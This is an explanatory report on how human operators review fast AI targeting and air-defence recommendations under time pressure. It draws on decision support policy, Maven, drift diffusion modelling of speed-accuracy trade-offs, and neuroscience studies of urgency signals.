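# Human decisions under time pressure and fast AI recommendations in military operations

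## The decision to accept or override a fast machine recommendation

Armed forces now use decision support systems, software that analyses data and can identify a target or recommend an action within seconds. A person makes the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation. How much that person adds depends on what they can do before the chance to act passes, which is sometimes very little. Suppose an air-defence officer on a warship sees a new contact, an object detected by the ship's sensors, labelled "hostile" with 94 percent confidence. The officer has twenty seconds to order an interception. They may give the order because of the label, spend some of that time looking for evidence for or against it, or hold fire.

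Holding fire would be an override, a human decision that goes against the machine's recommendation. The twenty seconds are the review time, the time between seeing a recommendation and having to decide on it. An officer who would choose to take a minute is under time pressure, whether or not they feel stressed. Time pressure matters because of the speed-accuracy trade-off, which means that a person makes more errors on the same kind of decision when deciding faster. To judge the label, the officer needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present (a contact, descending), understanding what it means (an attack, or an airliner on approach) and projecting what will happen next.

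Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe making a choice as evidence accumulation. In this account, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a decision threshold, at which point the person commits to a choice. An urgency signal, brain activity that pushes towards a response as time passes regardless of the evidence, can make the person commit sooner.

If the software is well calibrated, of every 100 contacts it labels hostile with 94 percent confidence, 94 are hostile and six are not, and nothing on the screen shows which six. Software that was well calibrated in testing may not remain so if the sensors, weather or enemy change. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that such confidence estimates are often dubious, because software that classifies images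 or objects can report a wrong answer with high confidence. They add that militaries generally lack tools to warn an operator when an output is more likely to be wrong.

### Support systems and autonomous weapons

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military decision support system by six functions. It collects many kinds of data in one continuously updated store. It uses that data to generate information for a particular user, such as a report for an air defender listing airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them. Users can build their own displays. The system also automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending the order to fire. It shares its data with other authorised users, and it connects directly to existing command and weapon systems so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

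Software that recommends an attack differs from an autonomous weapon because a person still decides whether to fire. The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that the directive doesn't cover decision support, which they call a gap. They argue that software that ranks targets and courses of action shapes the decision before a person gets involved.

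The same weapon system can act automatically or leave the decision to an operator, depending on its settings. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s, both later involved in mistaken shoot-downs, could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically when their operators switched that function on. When it was off, an operator had to judge the system's recommendation. The legal boundary may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive.

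### The four outcomes of advice

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or rejects it. For the officer and the contact with the hostile label, the combinations are these:

| | Officer accepts and fires | Officer rejects and holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** (an enemy missile) | Correct acceptance: the ship intercepts the missile | Under-reliance: the missile gets through |
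| **Label is wrong** (an airliner) | Over-reliance: the ship shoots down an airliner | Correct override: the airliner flies on |

The scheme follows *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which used it to score the decisions of West Point cadets and members of the public in an aircraft-identification task. The paper called accepting wrong advice "automation bias" and rejecting right advice "algorithm aversion". These terms are better used for tendencies in the person. In that sense, automation bias is the tendency to let machine advice replace one's own search for evidence, which produces over-reliance, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because a machine gave it, which produces under-reliance.

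The distinction between automation bias, which is a tendency, and over-reliance, which is an outcome, matters when someone judges a decision afterwards. An officer who searches hard, finds misleading evidence and fires on an airliner counts as over-relying in the table, even without automation bias. Much more often, automation bias goes unnoticed because the decision was correct. An officer who never checks anything will decide correctly on 94 of 100 such contacts, and the log of those 94 will look the same as the log of an officer who checked every one. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each participant's own identification before showing the advice, then testing for automation bias only where the two conflicted and the participant switched. An operational console that shows the label at the same moment as the contact leaves no record of the officer's own identification.

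The table also covers only cases in which the software produces a label. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. For an air-defence crew, silence from the system works as a recommendation that nothing is wrong, and they may never think to review it.

The table does not show that people should override the machine more often. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult stroke, because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they do. Whether a human reduces the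 risk depends on how often their interventions fall into each of the four boxes.

### The trust dilemma

An officer with twenty seconds to act on a machine recommendation faces a trust dilemma, a choice between accepting advice there is no time to verify and spending time on a check that may forfeit the advantage of speed. Whether the dilemma arises depends on the window (the time from first detection until the chance to act passes), the time the software takes to produce its recommendation, and the time a useful check takes. If the software's time and the check's time together fit inside the window, the officer can check. Suppose the window is thirty seconds, the software needs ten and a radio call to the contact needs twenty-five. The officer has only twenty seconds left for the call, and must either skip it or lose the chance to fire.

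On these numbers, software that needed two seconds would leave twenty-eight seconds, enough for the radio call. A faster machine should therefore ease the dilemma, and if it doesn't, something else has used up the time saved.

Operators accept fast recommendations partly because acting early has value in itself. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that when targeting cycles shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds, the adversary has less opportunity to adapt. Time spent checking a recommendation restores some of that opportunity. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe that operators verify less when a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation. To check such a recommendation independently, an officer would have to separate intercepted signals, radar tracks and imagery that the software has already merged, so the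 check may take longer. Organisations also want speed, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgement calls need.

An officer who skips the check approves based on the software's label alone. The officer would have approved the six wrong labels as readily as the 94 right ones, so the approval adds no information to the label. Anyone who later reads that the software identified the contact as hostile and the officer concurred will tend to count two sources when there was only one.

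### How much faster the analysis has become

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. It grew out of a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 and runs on a platform built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The system combines satellite imagery, drone video, signals intelligence and other feeds (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024). Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. When a user selects a detection, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and shows the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

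Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used this system to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which found that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with "roughly 20 people". The corps developed and tested the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, some of which included live fire at practice targets. The figure therefore compares staffing in an exercise with staffing in a war. Kahn and colleagues present it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but that does not follow from a hundredfold cut in people. Neither number measures the share of targets that the team got wrong.

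The most quoted statement about time savings comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, on 11 March 2026, during the campaign against Iran. He said advanced AI tools can "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days ...", while humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he named no specific systems, though he did say the tools were used to sift large amounts of data.

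According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Maven programme, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that rough recollection is accurate, software that only gathered data could make the work some 33 times faster without cutting the time people spend on analysis. A ten-hour job would still take eighteen minutes. Where the whole process from raw data to recommendation takes seconds, the software is also doing the analysis, and the person at the end is reviewing a conclusion that no human has reached independently.

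### Seconds, minutes and hours

The time scale of the decision affects how much of this a reviewer can make up for and which evidence is worth consulting.

CBS News reported that American destroyer crews in the Red Sea, under attack from Yemen's Houthi movement, often had only seconds to decide whether to engage a drone or ballistic missile and with which weapon. Task & Purpose gives a similar account of the destroyer USS Carney. When air defence crews have only seconds, reviewing a machine recommendation is close to a single act of recognition, and the most comparable research is laboratory work on rapid choice. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which limited its aircraft-identification rounds to ten or seven seconds, covers a similar timescale.

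Approving a target on land more often takes minutes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a scenario in which an analyst has chosen a target from a ranked list when new intelligence indicates it is about to move. The analyst asks the software for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. They have time to ask a question and get an answer. A finding about people sorting aircraft silhouettes in seven seconds applies poorly to this decision, because recognizing the target is only part of it.

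Planning takes hours or days. The US military's joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's schedule of air missions, lasts 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut one stage, the allocation of aircraft to missions, from 12–18 hours to a few hours. The software would produce the schedule in minutes, and most of the remaining time would be spent on review and revision. No such system exists yet, and much of what can be said about review at this timescale comes from case studies and similar projections. Planners could choose whether to use the time saved to strike sooner or to examine more alternatives than they do now.

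The time that matters for reviewing a recommendation is the time each person has per decision, however long the whole cycle takes, because a slow process can still consist of fast decisions. The air tasking cycle, for example, handles hundreds of targets at a time. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing them equally, with nothing else to do, would have 72 seconds per decision.

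### Steps in designing or judging a review

Someone who has to design, approve or judge a decision step of this kind can take the work in the following order.

1. Estimate what a person can do in the time. This means listing the checks that could expose a wrong recommendation, timing them, and finding out how accurate people are when they have only that long.
2. Work out when an override is justified. The answer turns on how often the software is right under the conditions at hand, how good the person's own evidence is, and what each of the two errors costs. Shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through are both disasters, but they need not weigh the same in every situation.
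3. Read the experimental evidence on how people treat machine advice, giving most weight to studies whose task, participants and time limits resemble the decision in question.
4. Set the review time and the workload together, since ten seconds for one contact is a different thing from ten seconds for each of forty. A fixed floor is one option, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes five seconds between a lethal recommendation and the engagement it authorises.
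5. Design the review and test it with wrong recommendations mixed in among the right ones. On ordinary traffic, a reviewer who accepts everything will score 94 out of 100.

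## Estimating how accuracy falls when time is cut

An officer with twenty seconds to assess a contact usually makes several quick judgements. They check the altitude readout to decide whether the contact is descending, then its heading to decide whether it is turning towards the ship. Each judgement is a choice between two answers. The drift diffusion model describes with an equation how a person accumulates evidence for such choices, which makes it possible to calculate how many more errors they will make when deciding faster.

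### The drift diffusion model

An altitude readout fluctuates, and the officer's perception adds more noise, so a single glance may suggest the wrong conclusion. Accumulating evidence helps because it averages out the noise. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) explains that the longer a person accumulates evidence, the less the decision depends on momentary fluctuations.

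The model follows one quantity, x, the balance of evidence between the two answers. Over each short interval dt, it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the quality of the evidence, or how much it favours the right answer per second on average. dW is a random fluctuation, equally likely to push either way, and s sets its size. The person commits to the right answer when x reaches the decision threshold +A, and to the wrong one when x reaches the other threshold, −A. A more cautious person has a higher A.

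The model's two remaining quantities are the starting point and non-decision time. The starting point is the value of x before any evidence arrives. It is zero for someone with no expectation, and closer to one threshold for someone who expects the answer that threshold represents. Non-decision time is the time needed to take in the display and then make the response, and it adds to the total response time whatever the threshold. *An expert guide to planning experimental tasks for evidence accumulation modelling*, by Boag, Innes and colleagues, puts the movement part at about 0.16 seconds for a key press.

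When x starts at zero, the formulas given by Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, reduce to:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) · tanh(Av/s²)

Here exp(y) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. With v and s both set to 1, they give these results:

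| Threshold A | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 s |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 s |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 s |

The constants are illustrative and do not come from measurements of air-defence crews, but the shape of the relationship is useful. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 saves about a second and adds less than two percentage points of error. Lowering it from 2 to 1 saves slightly more time but adds ten points. The last step saves only half a second and adds fifteen points. A crew that performs well with three seconds per judgement may therefore perform almost as well with two but much worse with one.

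The starting point determines which errors people make. Suppose the choice is between "missile" and "airliner", the threshold is 1, and an officer who expects an attack starts halfway towards "missile". Errors on real missiles fall from 11.9 to 3.2 percent, while errors on airliners rise to 35.6 percent. Boag, Strickland and colleagues, in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review experiments on safety-critical work and describe a similar bias in simulated air traffic control. Under time pressure, people looking for aircraft on conflicting paths lean towards answering "conflict", so they miss fewer conflicts but raise more false alarms.

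With an unbiased start, the basic model implies that wrong answers take as long on average as right ones, but people's errors are often faster or slower than their correct answers. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* (2022) found the basic model incompatible with both the human and the rat data. Modellers correct the mismatch by letting evidence quality and the starting point vary from one decision to the next. When evidence quality varies, slow decisions are more likely to rest on weak evidence and to be wrong. An officer who is still undecided near the end of the review time is probably looking at a difficult contact, so an extra second is likely to help less than the averages in the table suggest.

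### What a hard deadline adds

The formulas assume that people can take as long as they need to reach the threshold, and individual decision times vary widely around the mean. With a threshold of 2, the mean is 1.93 seconds, but 3 percent of decisions take longer than five seconds. A deadline of 1.93 seconds would leave 38 percent of decisions unfinished, even before allowing for non-decision time.

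A person who has not decided by the deadline can guess or fail to respond. Guessing at random on the unfinished 38 percent of decisions would raise the overall error rate from 1.8 to about 20 percent. Someone who knew about the deadline would make fewer errors by lowering the threshold beforehand. With a threshold of 1, only 5 percent of decisions are unfinished at 1.93 seconds, and guessing on those gives an overall error rate of about 14 percent. In air defence, failing to respond has the same effect as holding fire, unless the system fires by default.

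People can also lower the threshold during the decision, so that they act early on clear evidence and settle for weaker evidence as time runs out. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that someone facing a deadline should do this to get as many rewarded correct answers as possible, even though it makes slow decisions less accurate. They cite theoretical work by Frazier and Yu, which found that the threshold should start falling sooner when the deadline is shorter or when the person is less sure when it will arrive. By this reasoning, an officer who cannot tell whether the window will close in fifteen seconds or twenty-five should start accepting weaker evidence earlier than an officer with a reliable countdown.

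In laboratory tasks, answers given at the last moment can be no better than guesses. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (2016) reanalysed two experiments in which people had 1.5 seconds to judge the direction of motion on a screen, with no explicit penalty for answering late. In one experiment, participants typically missed only 0.5 percent of deadlines, but answers at the deadline were right 48 percent of the time, which is about chance. In the other, people were more accurate on easy trials than on hard ones at almost every response time, but accuracy on both fell to around 50 percent at the deadline. A supervisor who checked only whether answers arrived on time would miss these guesses, and would have to compare accuracy at different response times to find them.

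Missed responses become more common when a person has something else to remember. In the air traffic control experiments that Boag, Strickland and colleagues review, some participants also had to carry out a planned action when a particular kind of aircraft appeared. They raised their thresholds for detecting conflicts to avoid responding before they noticed such an aircraft. Under tighter deadlines, this caution meant they failed to respond to many more conflicts. The reviewers consider that rate of missed responses unacceptable for working controllers.

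The standard model also does not apply to very short deadlines. Boag, Innes and colleagues warn that such deadlines produce many fast guesses and cut off the slowest answers, leaving a pattern of response times that the model cannot fit. A designer who has measured accuracy at five and three seconds should not use the formula to extrapolate to half a second.

### Accuracy and processing time

Researchers can separate guesses from informed answers by making people or animals start a response before the evidence appears. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which monkeys chose between two dots by moving their eyes. The colour of a central spot showed which colour to look for. The spot's disappearance was the signal to move, but both dots were still yellow at that point.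 They changed colour 50 to 250 milliseconds later. Subtracting this delay from the reaction time gives the processing time, which is how long the colours were available to influence the choice.

The monkeys were right about half the time at short processing times, and their accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100 percent as processing time increased. Accuracy was halfway between those levels at 134 milliseconds for one monkey and 157 for the other. The middle half of the rise, from 62.5 to 87.5 percent correct, took only 24 and 40 milliseconds, respectively. Mean reaction time varied by less than 30 milliseconds between gaps that left the monkeys guessing and gaps that let them choose almost perfectly, so reaction time alone would have given little sign of the change in accuracy.

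These results show why average accuracy can mislead. A crew that gets 75 percent of contacts right may have moderately good evidence for every answer, or it may be guessing on half the contacts and getting the other half right. More time would help in either case, but a crew that is guessing on half the contacts may gain most from seeing the decisive information a little sooner.

The millisecond figures apply to monkeys distinguishing colours and do not carry over to an operations room, but the measurement method does. If an officer has twenty seconds from the alert to answer, and the contact's altitude history takes twelve seconds to load, the officer has at most eight seconds to process it. A test of the display should therefore record when each piece of information appeared as well as when the officer answered.

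Salinas and colleagues also modeled the eye-movement task. In the model, changing the threshold altered average accuracy and reaction time, but not accuracy at any given processing time. Getting visual information to the decision sooner raised accuracy at short processing times. Both changes seemed to occur when the monkeys knew that a larger reward was at stake. They reached the halfway point 20 to 30 milliseconds sooner, their average accuracy rose by roughly 10 percent, and their reactions slowed by about 10 milliseconds. The reward appeared to speed up their perception and slow down their preparation to move.

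### Lower thresholds and poorer evidence

A crew can make more errors because it accepts less evidence or because the evidence is worse. Suppose a crew in the worked example has a threshold of 1 and makes 11.9 percent errors in an average of 0.76 seconds. If it hurries and halves its threshold, errors rise to 26.9 percent and the average time falls to 0.23 seconds. If instead its display deteriorates and the quality of the evidence halves, errors also rise to 26.9 percent, but the average time rises to 0.92 seconds.

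Telling the hasty crew to take more care can restore its accuracy if it has the extra half second. The crew with the poor display needs a threshold of 2 to return to 11.9 percent errors, and its decisions would then take 3.05 seconds on average, four times as long as before the display deteriorated. Under the model, the time needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/v², so a third of the evidence quality requires nine times as long. This crew needs better information or more time, because telling it to be careful under the same deadline will mostly produce missed responses.

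The remedy depends on why accuracy fell. Boag, Strickland and colleagues suggest changing the interface when the display gives poor information, training operators when they use a poor strategy, and changing the work when an excessive workload has used up their attention.

Experiments support separating thresholds from evidence quality. Boag, Innes and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Ratcliff and Rouder varied task difficulty and instructions independently. Difficulty affected only evidence quality, and instructions to favour speed or accuracy affected only the threshold. But in 2014, Rae and colleagues found that urging people to hurry changed both their thresholds and the rate at which they accumulated evidence, and several later studies found the same. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) write in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation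 modelling* that experimental manipulations rarely affect only one component of the model.

Time pressure can therefore worsen the evidence a person extracts from an unchanged display. In a simulated maritime surveillance task, participants watched five shipping lanes from a drone's viewpoint, partly through cloud, and classified ships by the cranes, masts and lifeboats on deck. Boag, Strickland and colleagues report that tighter deadlines made participants devote more effort to the ships and accumulate evidence faster overall, but that this evidence distinguished less clearly between the right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell. Telling people to be careful can raise a threshold that time pressure has lowered, but it won't reliably restore evidence lost by looking too briefly.

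Separating the two causes takes a lot of data. Boag, Innes and colleagues recommend around 200 decisions per person in each condition, on a task hard enough that people make errors 5 to 35 percent of the time. A live exercise with a dozen engagements provides far too few decisions, so a designer will probably need a simulator.

### How far the model reaches

Researchers developed the drift diffusion model using simple choices that take about a second or two. Boag, Innes and colleagues note that some researchers advise using such models only when the average response time is under 1.5 seconds. The standard model assumes that people accumulate evidence in one uninterrupted process, but longer decisions are more likely to involve several stages.

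More recent work has applied evidence accumulation models to tasks closer to military ones. Boag, Strickland and colleagues cover studies of simulated air traffic control, maritime surveillance, driving, fingerprint comparison and the diagnosis of cell images. Many of these studies used a related model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up separately, and the person chooses the first answer to reach its threshold. The models fitted well even when decisions took two to ten seconds on average. In every study that increased time pressure, people lowered their thresholds, whether the pressure came from tighter deadlines, more items to process or an instruction to favour speed.

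The close fit supports using these models to measure performance on decisions that take several seconds, but it is weaker evidence about how people reach those decisions. Lerche and Voss (2019), whose work Boag, Innes and colleagues describe, simulated decisions that averaged about 7.4 seconds and deliberately broke the assumption of a single process. The standard model still fitted them well, so a good fit to decisions of this length cannot show that people made them through a single process.

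For air defence, the model is most useful for a single reading of a display. It may also describe a complete identification that takes a few seconds, as in Kahn and colleagues' ten- and seven-second rounds. A live radar track is harder to model because the standard version assumes that the evidence stays constant during a decision. If a descending contact levels off halfway through, the evidence changes, and the drift rate changes too. Extended versions allow for this but take much more computation.

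The standard model describes one decision followed by one response from a fixed set. A proportionality judgement, in which a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, involves several linked questions, such as who is in the building, whether the target is still there and whether a smaller weapon would do. The commander can also wait, choose another weapon or ask for another drone pass. Researchers therefore cannot apply the model to this judgement simply by assuming a slower decision.

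Some of the information may not be on the screen. More time with a display helps when the errors are random, because they tend to cancel out. Standage and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how long errors in the evidence persist. If a map labels a school as a warehouse, a person sees the same error every time they look at it. In the model, this is a negative drift. With v at −1 and s at 1, a person with a threshold of 1 reaches the wrong answer 88 percent of the time, and a more cautious person with a threshold of 2 does so 98 percent of the time. Thinking longer about the same map makes the mistake more likely, and only a different source can correct it.

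Estimating an error rate also requires a correct answer to compare decisions with. Reasonable commanders and lawyers may disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, even when they agree on the facts. Accumulation models can handle choices with no objectively right answer, such as which of two products someone prefers, but they then predict what people choose and how quickly, not how often they are wrong.

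With a small enough v, the formula would return a decision time of twenty minutes, but the result would mean nothing unless measurements supported that value. For a decision this long, a better guide is how long each check takes, such as the time intelligence staff need to say who is in the building. Accuracy will also not follow the model's smooth curve as time is cut. It may hardly change while there is still time for every check, then drop suddenly when there is no longer time for one of them.

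## What time pressure and stress do in the brain

In the drift diffusion model, a person who hurries lowers the decision threshold and commits on less evidence. If that threshold is a level of activity that brain cells must reach before the person responds, the level should fall under time pressure, but in most recordings it stays the same. Instead, the activity starts closer to that level, and an urgency signal unrelated to the evidence helps push the activity up to it. If the same happens in an officer judging a radar contact, time pressure itself drives part of the decision, independently of the radar data.

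### How researchers measure a decision

Many of the experiments use the same task, in which a participant watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most or few of the dots may move at random, but the rest move together to the left or right, and the participant reports their shared direction. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the coherence, which is the share of dots that move together.

In single-neuron recording, researchers place an electrode beside one brain cell and count its electrical impulses. The method is accurate to the millisecond, but it covers only a few cells in one region and is used mostly in animals. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the summed activity of very many cells through electrodes on the scalp. It is also fast but locates activity poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It locates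 activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood response lags by several seconds, which blurs the timing of activity during quick decisions.

These three methods show which brain activity accompanies a decision, but not whether that activity causes it. Deep brain stimulation comes closer to testing cause. Surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers can switch the current on and off to see whether the patient's choices change. They can also record brain activity through the same electrodes.

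### The firing level at commitment

Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Neurons in this part of the parietal cortex become more active as evidence builds up for an eye movement to a particular place. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and looked at one of two targets when ready. The experimenters encouraged speed by rewarding correct answers immediately, and encouraged accuracy by withholding the reward until 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots started moving, so a very quick answer did not bring the reward sooner.

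The two monkeys took 176 and 159 milliseconds longer when the rewards favoured accuracy over speed, and they made fewer errors. In a model fitted to their choices, speed pressure reduced the evidence they required by 58 percent for one monkey and 23 percent for the other.

The researchers recorded 35 neurons in each condition. A neuron's firing reached the same level just before an eye movement to the target it represented, regardless of how strong the motion was, how quickly the answer came, or whether the reward scheme favored speed or accuracy. But in the first 200 milliseconds after the dots began to move, before firing reflected their direction, average firing was 15 percent lower in the accuracy condition than in the speed condition. Firing then climbed faster under speed pressure, by about the same amount for every strength of motion.

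Averaging the firing over both directions and all strengths of motion cancels out the evidence and leaves the urgency signal. This signal grew during each decision and was larger under speed pressure. In one monkey the difference was present before the dots started moving, and in the other it appeared 100 milliseconds after they started.

Hanks and colleagues then put the measured urgency signals into an accumulation model and kept everything else the same in both conditions. The model closely reproduced the monkeys' accuracy and reaction times. The signal's growth over time explained the change in behaviour better than its higher starting level did. This evidence is stronger than an ordinary correlation because the researchers measured the size of the difference in the neurons instead of adjusting it to fit the choices. However, it comes from two animals, and the researchers did not alter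 the signal to test whether the choices would change.

Both monkeys kept answering slowly for several daily sessions after the experimenters removed the reward delay that had made them cautious. One sped up over 15 sessions once the experimenters had also dropped the time-out for errors. The other sped up only when the dots began to vanish after 600 milliseconds on half the trials. A crew that drills at one pace might likewise keep that pace in a situation that calls for a different one, although two monkeys are weak evidence for that.

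### Urgency in people facing a deadline

*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, by Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, found a similar pattern in people. In its first experiment, 21 participants judged moving dots with either no time limit or a 1.4-second deadline. They earned half a cent for a right answer, and lost half a cent for a wrong one and five cents for missing the deadline.

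The deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8 to 77.8 percent. Participants missed the deadline on about one trial in 700, but their accuracy had fallen to chance by the time it arrived, as in the 1.5-second experiments described earlier. Even at the response time where they did best, they were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent without a deadline. So some of the loss of accuracy was there from the beginning of the decision, and the rest grew as time ran out.

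In some tasks, slower answers are more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats watched light flashes on two sides and could choose a side at any time. Most were more accurate when they waited longer, because each flash added information.

An EEG rhythm of 8 to 14 cycles a second over the motor cortex weakens as a person gets ready to move a hand. Under the deadline, this rhythm was already weaker on both sides of the brain before the dots moved, so both hands were readier to press. By the time of the response, the hand that pressed was equally prepared with and without the deadline, but the other hand was more prepared under the deadline. The gap between the two hands narrowed further on slower answers, so a person who answered late was close to giving the opposite answer.

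Murphy and colleagues also calculated which pattern of urgency would have earned participants the most money. Urgency should have stayed low for most of the available time and risen steeply just before the deadline. Instead, it rose steadily from early on, so participants gave up accuracy sooner than they needed to, even though they had practised with the deadline and knew it well. A reliable countdown on a console may help an officer pace a decision, but this result suggests that it won't make the pacing ideal.

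### A change across the whole brain or several separate ones

Murphy and colleagues proposed that urgency comes from a rise in gain, which is how strongly brain cells respond to input. A small cluster of cells in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, sends the chemical noradrenaline to almost the entire cortex and could raise gain everywhere at once. Pupil size is an indirect measure of activity in the locus coeruleus, because under constant lighting the pupil tends to widen when these cells are more active.

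In a second group of 23 people, pupils were wider under the deadline even before the dots moved. They also widened more during slow decisions than during quick ones, but only under the deadline. The researchers then simulated a small network of brain cells and found that raising its gain during the decision reproduced both the errors and the main features of the EEG. This makes gain a plausible source of urgency, but the researchers inferred the change in gain from pupil size rather than measuring it, and they allow that other circuits could contribute.

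If gain rose everywhere, urgency should affect every stage from seeing the stimulus to pressing the button. Steinemann, O'Connell and Kelly (2018), in *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, measured several stages at once in 16 people. Participants judged which of two overlaid patterns of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, had the stronger contrast, and answered by pressing a button with the left or right thumb. A coloured cue before each trial told them whether to favour speed or accuracy. The two patterns flickered at different rates, so each produced its own visual signal in the EEG.

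Urgency appeared in the preparation of thumb movements but not in earlier stages. Before the contrast changed, speed cues made both thumbs readier to press but did not raise the starting level of a separate EEG signal that tracks accumulated evidence regardless of which hand will respond. On slower trials, that signal was usually lower at the time of the response, as expected if urgency made up the difference at a later stage.

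Speed cues also affected muscle activity. The time from the first muscle activity to the click fell from 140 to 130 milliseconds. The thumb that did not press produced more small bursts of activity, an average of 56 per person compared with 42 under accuracy cues.

At the visual stage, by contrast, speed cues increased the difference between the signals from the stronger and the weaker pattern, and participants were more often correct when that difference was larger. They apparently saw the contrast a little more clearly when they hurried, which offset only part of the accuracy lost to urgency. This does not fit the idea that urgency reduces accuracy through a uniform boost across the whole brain. Steinemann and colleagues also found that pupils were wider under speed pressure and that wider pupils were associated with the sharper visual signal, so the same noradrenaline system may help performance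 as well as hurt it.

Evidence is therefore mixed on whether hurrying changes the quality of what people take in. Hanks and colleagues found no consistent change in monkeys, Steinemann and colleagues found an improvement, and the maritime surveillance experiment described earlier showed a decline. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the variation in results. A person can take in the contrast of two patterns without searching, but has to look for masts and cranes to identify a ship behind cloud. For an officer, reading altitude, heading and speed from different parts of a display is closer to the ship task.

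### Prefrontal activity and the urge to respond

Because fMRI is slow, Ivanoff, Branning and Marois (2008) slowed the decision down in *fMRI Evidence for a Dual Process Account of the Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*. Thirteen people watched dots that at first moved at random. On the most important trials, the coherence (the share of dots moving in the same direction) then rose by one percentage point a second, starting at an unpredictable moment. On other trials, it never rose. Participants pressed a button when they detected a direction, and they answered about three seconds sooner when the instructions stressed speed.

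The instructions affected activity in two frontal regions. These were the posterior lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the frontal lobe, and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which is near the midline and helps to start actions. In both, less activity had built up in response to the motion by the time a hurried participant answered. Hurried participants answered when there was less motion to see, so less evidence had accumulated. The lower activity therefore does not show that hurry switches off the prefrontal cortex. On trials with no coherent motion, both regions were more active under speed instructions than under accuracy instructions.

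Ivanoff and colleagues concluded that speed instructions raise an internal urge to respond, through the pre-SMA, and reduce the evidence a person requires, through the lateral prefrontal cortex. They based this distinction on differences between individuals. In the pre-SMA, people whose background activity rose most under speed instructions showed the largest drop in evidence-related activity. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, the size of the drop correlated with how far each person's willingness to report motion had shifted. Both correlations were a little over 0.6, but with 13 people the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

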